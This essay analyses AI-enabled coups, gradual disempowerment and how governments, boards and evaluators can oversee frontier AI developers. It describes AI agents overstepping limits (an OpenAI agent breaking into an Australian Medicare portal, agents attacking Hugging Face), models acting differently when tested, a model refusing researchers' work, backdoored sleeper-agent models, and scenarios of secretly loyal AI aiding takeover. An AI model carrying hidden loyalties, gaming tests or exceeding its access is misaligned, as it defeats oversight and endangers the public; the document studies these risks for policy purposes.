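An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, passing every test while secretly serving somebody, most likely the head of the company that built it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a simple version is possible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only send the model questions, without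 access to its weights or training data. So auditors can find a hidden objective if the developer gives them enough access, although these teams were not facing a company with much better AI than their own.

The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else has, either because the company has not released it or because they have reserved its most dangerous abilities for themselves. They could use it to hack other people's military systems, build their own weapons, or plan an ordinary political takeover.

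One scenario in the report combines all three. In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development and the chips it needs into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Congress could stop this by refusing to fund it, or could require Reeves to share control with other officials. If the president had taken over private laboratories without Congress's permission, a court could order him to give them back, as the Supreme Court did when Truman seized the steel mills.

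Reeves then develops an AI system that can improve itself, and gradually replaces his researchers with systems that only he controls. While any researchers remain, Congress can question them, and they can resign or report what they have seen. Once he has replaced them all, nobody inside the project can refuse his orders.

Reeves begins to worry that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. His AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and he orders his AI workforce to do it. At this stage nobody outside knows enough to bring a case or start an investigation.

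The army tests the new systems thoroughly but finds nothing wrong, because every other developer is too far behind to help. It then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves, although it could have refused to depend on one supplier or kept human crews for the weapons near the capital. When the president moves towards conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. A court could rule against him and Congress could vote to dismiss him, but only the army could enforce either decision, and its machines obey Reeves.

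Congress, the courts and the army therefore have their best chances early, before Reeves has done anything obviously illegal. His plan is also fragile, because the hidden loyalty has to pass from each generation of AI to the next without failing or being noticed. If each transfer had a 90% chance of success, the loyalty would survive five transfers only about 59% of the time.

In another of the scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that can disable important officials, and then takes over the country. A breakup is an ordinary structural remedy in competition law, and attempting one leads to a coup here only because the government waited until the company had an industrial base it could turn into an army.

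### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar thinks slower changes deserve more attention than they get. Her scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, begins in 2029. An American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

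By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. Apex wants to merge with a competitor, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power for American AI. The president proposes to block the deal, but the council's economic models predict that this would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory, and the merger goes ahead. By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size. AI systems that quietly favour the merged company write most of the council's proposals, evaluate them, and filter the news that everybody else reads.

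In this scenario, nobody surrounds the White House or defies a judge. American merger law would give the government a strong case against the deal, but the law has no effect unless officials enforce it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that elections might also continue, with candidates competing to offer voters the most generous state payments while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment.

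Kulveit and colleagues describe how states could gradually become less dependent on their citizens without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments replace officials and soldiers because rival countries do. Attempts to repair the damage can make it worse. If the government pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they depend more on the government, which still doesn't need them. People might remain rich and free to vote but gradually lose influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford to live.

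Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people earn money for them or can threaten their power. They expect AI to remove the first reason, as oil sometimes does, and call the result the "intelligence curse". But the evidence about oil is disputed, and oil states differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given Oman's health record.

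Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, found that autocrats with oil money built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat, so future rulers might behave more like the one in Equatorial Guinea. They are more hopeful about countries like Norway, which was a well-run democracy before it found oil. Hadshar is less sure, because Equatorial Guinea gets about 90% of its revenue from oil, three times Norway's share, and nobody knows whether Norway's institutions would have survived that much dependence on oil.

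| Route | How fast | Does anyone plan it? | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Years of preparation, then hours or days | Yes | One person or a small group |
| Extreme power concentration | About six years in the Apex scenario | Partly, as leaders seek advantages and others go along | A few executives and officials |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slowly, with no single turning point | Nobody has to | Possibly no human being |
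| Intelligence curse | As fast as AI replaces workers | No, each organisation follows its own interests | Owners of AI and other capital, and the state |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear. It is non-linear because small disruptions can weaken a society until one event suddenly causes a catastrophe.

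The slower routes are harder for citizens to resist in one respect. In Fearon's model, cancelling an election signals citizens to resist, because everyone sees it at once. If elections take place on schedule but decide less each time, citizens never get that signal. A coup is an obvious violation that people can act against, but they may have very little time.

### Machines still need people

Robots break down, and data centres need electricity, cooling and new chips. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company. A dictator whose army ran on those chips would depend on foreigners who could refuse to supply him. Armies also tend to buy new technology slowly, so a fully automated army could be decades away.

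Hadshar accepts that military purchasing is usually slow, but notes that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. She worries most about an army that resists AI for a long time and then buys it in a hurry, without having learned how to check it. A coup would not need a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army believed the plotters had already won. Chips that a ruler already owns would keep working for years after foreigners stopped selling new ones.

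The need for people therefore protects a country better against a lasting dictatorship than against a coup. Robots used in a three-day coup can manage without spare parts, but a dictator who wants to rule for thirty years needs people to repair the robots and run power stations and chip factories, or machines that can do that work. Hadshar cites no date for such machines. She thinks manual workers might gain bargaining power at first, because AI could replace accountants before electricians. They could use that time to demand stronger institutions.

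### Opponents with AI of their own

Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can use AI too. It could help a small newspaper read thousands of government contracts, or help a legislature's staff find a dangerous clause in a long bill. Hadshar agrees that this might leave the public better informed than today. But she expects the most powerful organisations to have better models, more data and more computing power.

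A checker doesn't always need to be as capable as the people it checks, though. One leaked document can expose a plot that took thousands of AI systems to plan. A gap in capability matters most where only an equally capable AI could recognise the problem, as in the tests of Reeves's weapons.

Almost nobody wants a handful of people to run the world, including most people who are rich and powerful now. But Hadshar argues that they may not see it coming, or may see it too late, and that companies and countries are already racing for dominance even though the race could end badly for them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out this opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that would reduce it. For example, people might organise against AI long before it could disempower them,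 because they expected it to.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer "Not necessarily", because companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But that explains only how opponents might lose. Events in 2026 give each side some support. Fear of faster AI led to calls for restraint and a voluntary White House accord within weeks, but no law by early December.

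Democracies also let pensioners and unemployed people vote, even though they pay less tax than workers, which suggests that political rights don't depend entirely on economic usefulness. However, most workers expect to grow old and many fear losing their jobs, so they have selfish reasons to protect those groups. If hardly anybody worked, the state's remaining reasons to respect voters would be habit, belief and fear of resistance.

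### Cleverness and obedience

Intelligence is different from power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a conversation in which someone defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals. Someone else replied that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. All three have power because very many people follow their instructions. An AI system that could plan better than any of them would still need somebody to carry out its plan.

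Forethought answers that its scenarios involve an enormous AI workforce, which could both plan and follow orders. If AI systems became as efficient as the human brain, a company might run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. They would help a ruler with every task that AI and robots could carry out, but they would not make people accept him as legitimate, and that acceptance would matter as long as he still needed any people.

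AI systems that replace soldiers and officials also have to obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a state guides its citizens by threatening to punish them and cannot threaten AI systems in the same way. Dictators would have machines they could not control and many unemployed, angry citizens. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although OpenAI had not asked them to, and it would be unwise to put such agents in charge of a presidential guard.

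Unreliable AI might not protect citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI systems that only pretended to be loyal might help a dictator seize power and later take it from him. Developers are also working hard to make AI obedient, for good commercial and safety reasons. If they succeed, dictators would face one less obstacle, and a lot would depend on whether the systems obey the law or whoever is giving the orders.

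### The ruler's calculation with AI

In the earlier example, the ruler gets 2 by obeying the constitution and 5 by violating it successfully, so she does better by obeying only if her chance of being removed for a violation is above 60%. AI could change that chance, the value of a successful violation and the value of obeying.

In the earlier example, each of the ten groups has an independent 70% chance of resisting, and any six can remove her. If AI that always obeys her replaces some of the groups, six of the remaining groups must resist to remove her.

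| Groups that AI replaces | Chance that the ruler falls |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 0% |

Replacing two groups out of ten is enough to change her decision, even though most people still have their jobs and are as willing to resist as before. The result depends on which jobs AI takes. If the remaining groups were the hardest to replace, such as the engineers who run the power stations, fewer of them might be enough to stop her. If four groups were replaced and any four of the other six could stop her, she would fall about 74% of the time and would do better to obey.

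AI that can refuse illegal orders changes the result even more. Copies of one model would probably all make the same choice. Suppose these copies replaced four groups and had a 70% chance of jointly refusing an illegal order. If removing her still took six groups, she would lose power about 73% of the time, compared with 12% if the copies always obeyed.

AI could also make a successful violation more valuable. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on how autocrats use institutions to appease powerful elites while repressing other citizens. A ruler whose AI did the elites' work could stop paying them and keep the money. If that raised the value of success from 5 to 10, she would obey only if her chance of removal was above 80%, and replacing a single group would be enough to tempt her. But if AI also doubled the value of lawful office from 2 to 4, the threshold would return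 to 60%. Her allies might also refuse to help her if they realised that she would soon have no use for them.

AI could also change how much a fight would destroy. Under Fearon's formula, a party with a 90% chance of winning a fight accepts elections if it expects to win at least 45% of them, when fighting would destroy half of what there is to win. Strikes and desertions cause much of that damage. If automated factories kept working and a fight destroyed only a tenth, the party would accept elections only if it expected to win at least 81% of them. But an economy that depended on a few hundred data centres might be easier to wreck. If the losing side could destroy 70% of what there is to win, the party would accept elections if it expected to win at least 27% of them.

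## Can a state still govern a company that outpaces it?

A government can control a company that is far better at building AI if officials have power over something the company needs and can find out what the company is doing. By December 2026, governments had many ways to hurt a frontier developer. But they knew little about its unreleased models, and the fines in AI laws were small compared with what the developer could earn from a lead.

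### A company with an army

The closest precedent is the English East India Company, which received a monopoly on English trade with Asia from Elizabeth I in 1600. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By the early 1800s it had an army of roughly 200,000 men, which historians often describe as twice the size of Britain's.

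The company also had influence in Parliament. In 1695 an inquiry found that it had spent heavily on bribes, and Parliament sent Sir Thomas Cooke, one of the company's leading directors, to the Tower of London. By the 1770s many members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats. In 1767 the company had agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, so ministers had a reason to want it to prosper.

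Parliament got its chance to regulate the company in 1772, when war, a famine in Bengal and a European banking crisis left the company unable to pay its debts and it asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, created a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters about revenue, government and war. The Act worked badly, partly because the councillors could outvote the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and usually did so for two years.

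In 1783 the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North tried to hand control of the East India Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. Pitt's narrower India Act passed in 1784. It created a Board of Control, whose members included ministers, with power to read the company's papers and change its orders on war, revenue and government. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

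Parliament took the rest gradually, mostly when the company's charter came up for renewal. In 1813 it opened trade with India to other British merchants but left the company its monopolies on tea and trade with China. In 1833 it ended the company's trading but let it keep governing India. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act 1858 transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. The company had begun collecting taxes 93 years before that transfer, and 19 years before even the Board of Control was created.

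### Why the company gave way

Parliament could govern the East India Company without matching its army in India. The company's charter expired every twenty years, and the directors had to ask for a new one. The directors and many of the shareholders lived in London, where the company kept its warehouses and bank accounts. Most of its officers hoped to retire to Britain. The company also needed the Royal Navy, whose ships had helped it retake Calcutta in 1757. When its European soldiers protested in 1859 about their transfer to the Crown, the government let them resign, and about 10,000 went home.

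The main weakness in Britain's oversight of the East India Company was slow information. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta by sail, so ministers waited a year for an answer and often learned of a war after it had started. Prosecution was also slow. The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings in 1787 for his conduct in India, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

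The East India Company is a less encouraging precedent for AI because the Company, though stronger than many Indian states, had no better ships or guns than the British government, whereas an AI developer could have a lead over its own government too. The developer might also never need a bailout, as the Company did. On the other hand, an American developer's executives and most of its computers are in the United States, so officials there don't have to wait six months for a letter, as British officials did with India.

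When a state takes over a powerful company, the company's power passes to the state. The people of India could vote out neither the East India Company nor the British government that replaced it in 1858.

### What a government can reach

Data centres are the part of an AI company that a state can most easily act against. A large one uses as much electricity as a city, and its owner cannot hide it or move it quickly. Officials can refuse a building permit or order the electricity company to disconnect it. Voters can also intervene. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mainly over electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A company with a capability lead still depends on the power grid, but its lead makes disconnection more harmful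 to everyone else, because hospitals and ministries may be relying on the same computers. A company can also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi.

Governments can also restrict access to chips. The United States decides which countries may buy the best American ones, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this is to do consistently. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November it issued a rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Export controls do not stop an American developer from buying chips at home, so the government would need a different power for that. If it did cut off new chips, the developer would still have its existing ones, and could do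 more with them every month if its software were improving quickly.

Incorporation gives a state some control over how a company runs itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. A charity controlled OpenAI, and when the company wanted to reorganise its business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the plan for about a year and obtained promises about safety and the charity's control before letting it go ahead in October 2025. Their power came from charity law, and having better AI would not have helped OpenAI escape it. Ordinary companies can move more easily, as Tesla did in 2024 when it reincorporated from Delaware to Texas.

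Criminal penalties apply to individuals, so they don't become a weaker deterrent as the company gets richer. But prosecutors usually have to prove what somebody knew or intended, which is difficult if an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's records. A foreign government would also have to get the suspects extradited.

Emergency powers can be a government's fastest option. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A government could go further and seize a developer's offices and computers, but an American president would probably need Congress to agree, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could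 not seize the steel mills without its authorization. Soldiers could occupy the offices in an afternoon, but the government would still need the engineers to explain what was running there, and they might not know if AI systems had done most of the research.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments are also customers, and they can stop buying. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to use that power against Anthropic.

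The Department of War had been using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions. The department could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules. Instead, on 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two statutes. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes one of them as rarely used.

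Anthropic challenged both decisions and got opposite results. A federal court in California blocked one on 26 March, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (Anthropic, 2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August the California judge held that the blocked decision was "unlawful retaliation". But the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other decision. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during a war, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). On 25 September they upheld the decision by two votes to one.

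The D.C. Circuit majority asked only whether Hegseth's fears were reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the department worried people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid its contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other parts of the government may still buy it.

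Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

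The department showed that it could do without Anthropic, but it did not get the restrictions lifted. It could break with the company partly because it had other suppliers. In July 2025 it had given contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If Claude had been years ahead of rival models, dropping it would have weakened the American military, and Anthropic could have held out for better terms. Like any other customer, a government has more bargaining power when its supplier has comparable rivals.

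The case also shows that a government can use its power to loosen a company's safeguards as easily as to tighten them. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But by the same argument, a government that wanted to spy on its own citizens could punish the company that refused to help.

### When the company knows first

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending.

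OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

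Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He called the breach "not super-sophisticated", but agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI itself found no sign that its agents had seen personal health records.

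A duty to report such incidents would help, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. It would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI itself had apparently not noticed the breach. OpenAI now uses its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A regulator without access to those records, or a comparable budget, has to accept the company's account.

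Testing also has limits. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A regulator who watches 10,000 random tasks has about a 63% chance of seeing it, and watching 30,000 raises the chance to about 95%. But this assumes the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If it can recognise a test and behaves well during one, more tests of the same kind will not help.

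Bank supervisors already rely on information from companies that understand their own systems better than the supervisors do. Large banks use their own models to calculate how much they might lose, and supervisors check the results. In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase adopted a model that roughly halved its reported risk. The bank's main federal supervisor did not question the change at the time, and the unit lost more than $6 billion that year.

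An AI regulator that needed AI to do its own work could end up relying on a company it was investigating. If only the leading model could follow a developer's safety reports, the regulator might use that model to read them, even if the same developer had made it. It could instead use a competitor's model, or run an older one on its own computers. An older model could still check whether a company's reports contradicted one another or whether records were missing, but it would be less likely to notice a deception designed by a much better system.

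### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act, which sets rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, examining a model and, if necessary, ordering a company to withdraw it from the market. But the Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research might have few duties under the Act.

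California's law covers some internal use. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers in the state to publish their safety plans and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. It would probably not have forced OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, though, because it counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody is killed or injured as a result. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for reports.

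| Rules | Who they cover | Who hears about incidents, and when | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The state, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
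| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | The company's own board | None |

Many other state laws regulate the use of AI. An Illinois law, for example, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. Such laws can protect people from a bad product, but they do not give a state information about what a laboratory is building.

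In early December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Without such a law, President Trump's administration had spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Its efforts included a legislative framework, a proposed statement from the FTC, and an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

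The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would allow stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This requirement would be the most useful rule yet for spotting a runaway lead, because it would apply to the activity that could create one. But Congress had not passed the bill.

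The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is one page long and voluntary. The companies promise internal controls, for example to stop models from hacking into other people's computers, as well as a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and board oversight (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026; Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this kind of arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the question is fair when the company being checked pays the auditor.

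### Eleven days of sales

The largest fine in these laws, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. For a fast-growing company, it is an even smaller share of current sales, because the EU calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a developer's annual sales rose from €20 billion to €60 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be €600 million, or less than four days of current sales. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would take in enough to cover California's $1 million fine in about ten and a half minutes.

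Suppose the developer with €60 billion in annual sales could release a model three months earlier by skipping a required safety test, and would sell 10% more during those months. Its extra sales would be €1.5 billion, and if half of that were profit, it would gain €750 million. Skipping the test would be profitable even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine of €600 million. If it had only an even chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be €300 million.

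The lead could be worth far more than three months of extra sales. If the new model helped to design the next one, the developer might keep some of its advantage even after paying a fine. A fine proportional to turnover works best against a company that breaks the law to make a little more money each year. It works badly against one that expects to win the whole market, and a fixed fine works even worse.

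Ordering the model off the EU market would hurt the developer more than a fine. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a six-month ban would cost it €6 billion in sales, ten times the maximum fine. But Europeans would lose the model too, and they would miss it more if nobody else offered anything as good. Their hospitals and businesses would then press the Commission to give in.

### Boards and trusts

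A company's directors can act before any regulator knows there is a problem. They have the right to see its records and dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive in November 2023.

The directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back in charge within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

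The directors had the legal power they needed, but they depended on employees who supported Altman and stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Microsoft could offer those employees computers and salaries, so the existence of a rival weakened this check. The directors also knew less than the people they supervised. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

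After the reorganisation of October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company and could appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee at the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model. Blocking a release is less drastic than dismissing the chief executive, and employees may be less likely to resist it. But almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first, so they were largely supervising themselves. The committee's power also may not cover the company's use of an unreleased model for its own research.

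If AI systems replaced most of a company's employees, the board might find it easier to dismiss the chief executive. But if those systems followed his instructions, the directors would need a court and perhaps the police to remove him from office.

Anthropic lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose some of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees own no shares, so they do not profit when the company releases a model early. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust can therefore resist a few investors who want the company to move faster, but it could lose its powers if nearly all of them did.

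## Which constraints do not need a rival of equal strength?

A limit can still work once a leader is far ahead of its rivals only if the leader still has a reason to comply. Breaking the limit might require a key that somebody else holds, or AI systems that would refuse the order. Other limits depend on the leader's goodwill, and the leader could drop them once they became inconvenient.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to seizing power. It expects some, such as government oversight and contract terms that the software enforces, to survive because no one person can remove them. It adds that leaders may think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. A safeguard that a determined leader could remove may therefore still help by preventing that opportunity from arising.

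### Dividing control inside the leader

If competition between firms disappears, the law could try to create it inside the remaining firm. Crane imagines a regulator dividing a monopoly into units that share its technology but make their own commercial decisions, each run by an AI programmed to act as though its unit were the whole company. American law would have to change first, because the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one firm, so an agreement between them cannot be a conspiracy.

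Crane himself doubts that this would work for long, partly because the owner would keep all the power. Standard Oil's headquarters, for example, could deny William Burton equipment while the Indiana company was a subsidiary.

Dividing control over the AI itself looks more promising. Forethought recommends rules under which no single person can direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and security that works even against a company's senior executives. Such rules have to bind the person at the top too. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs, so one officer cannot launch a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

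Suppose three of five key holders must agree before anyone can start the most capable system, and each independently has a 30% chance of obeying an illegal order. The order then succeeds about 16% of the time. If the chief executive chooses the key holders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, it succeeds about 94% of the time. The choice of key holders therefore matters more than the number of keys. A group that included a judge, a legislative committee and a foreign government would be harder to fill with loyalists than a company's own board. The leading company would have to comply as long as it needed the keys, but it could bypass them if an engineer had kept an unlocked copy of the model.

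Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers. If each supplier has a 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty, an army with one supplier has a 5% chance that all its AI systems are disloyal. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least two are disloyal is only 0.7%, if the risks are independent. But the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14%, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal systems would fight the disloyal ones. The army also needs more than one supplier whose products it would accept, although the other suppliers' products could be somewhat worse than the leader's.

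### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would examine models during training, report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

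The companies then bargained over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

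Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six employees of the testing organisation METR received desks, company computers and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, of which METR has the highest. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other research groups. One of the three, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and sets out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

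| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
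| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, examining the company's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves team members and chooses which employees they may talk to. Apollo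 can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

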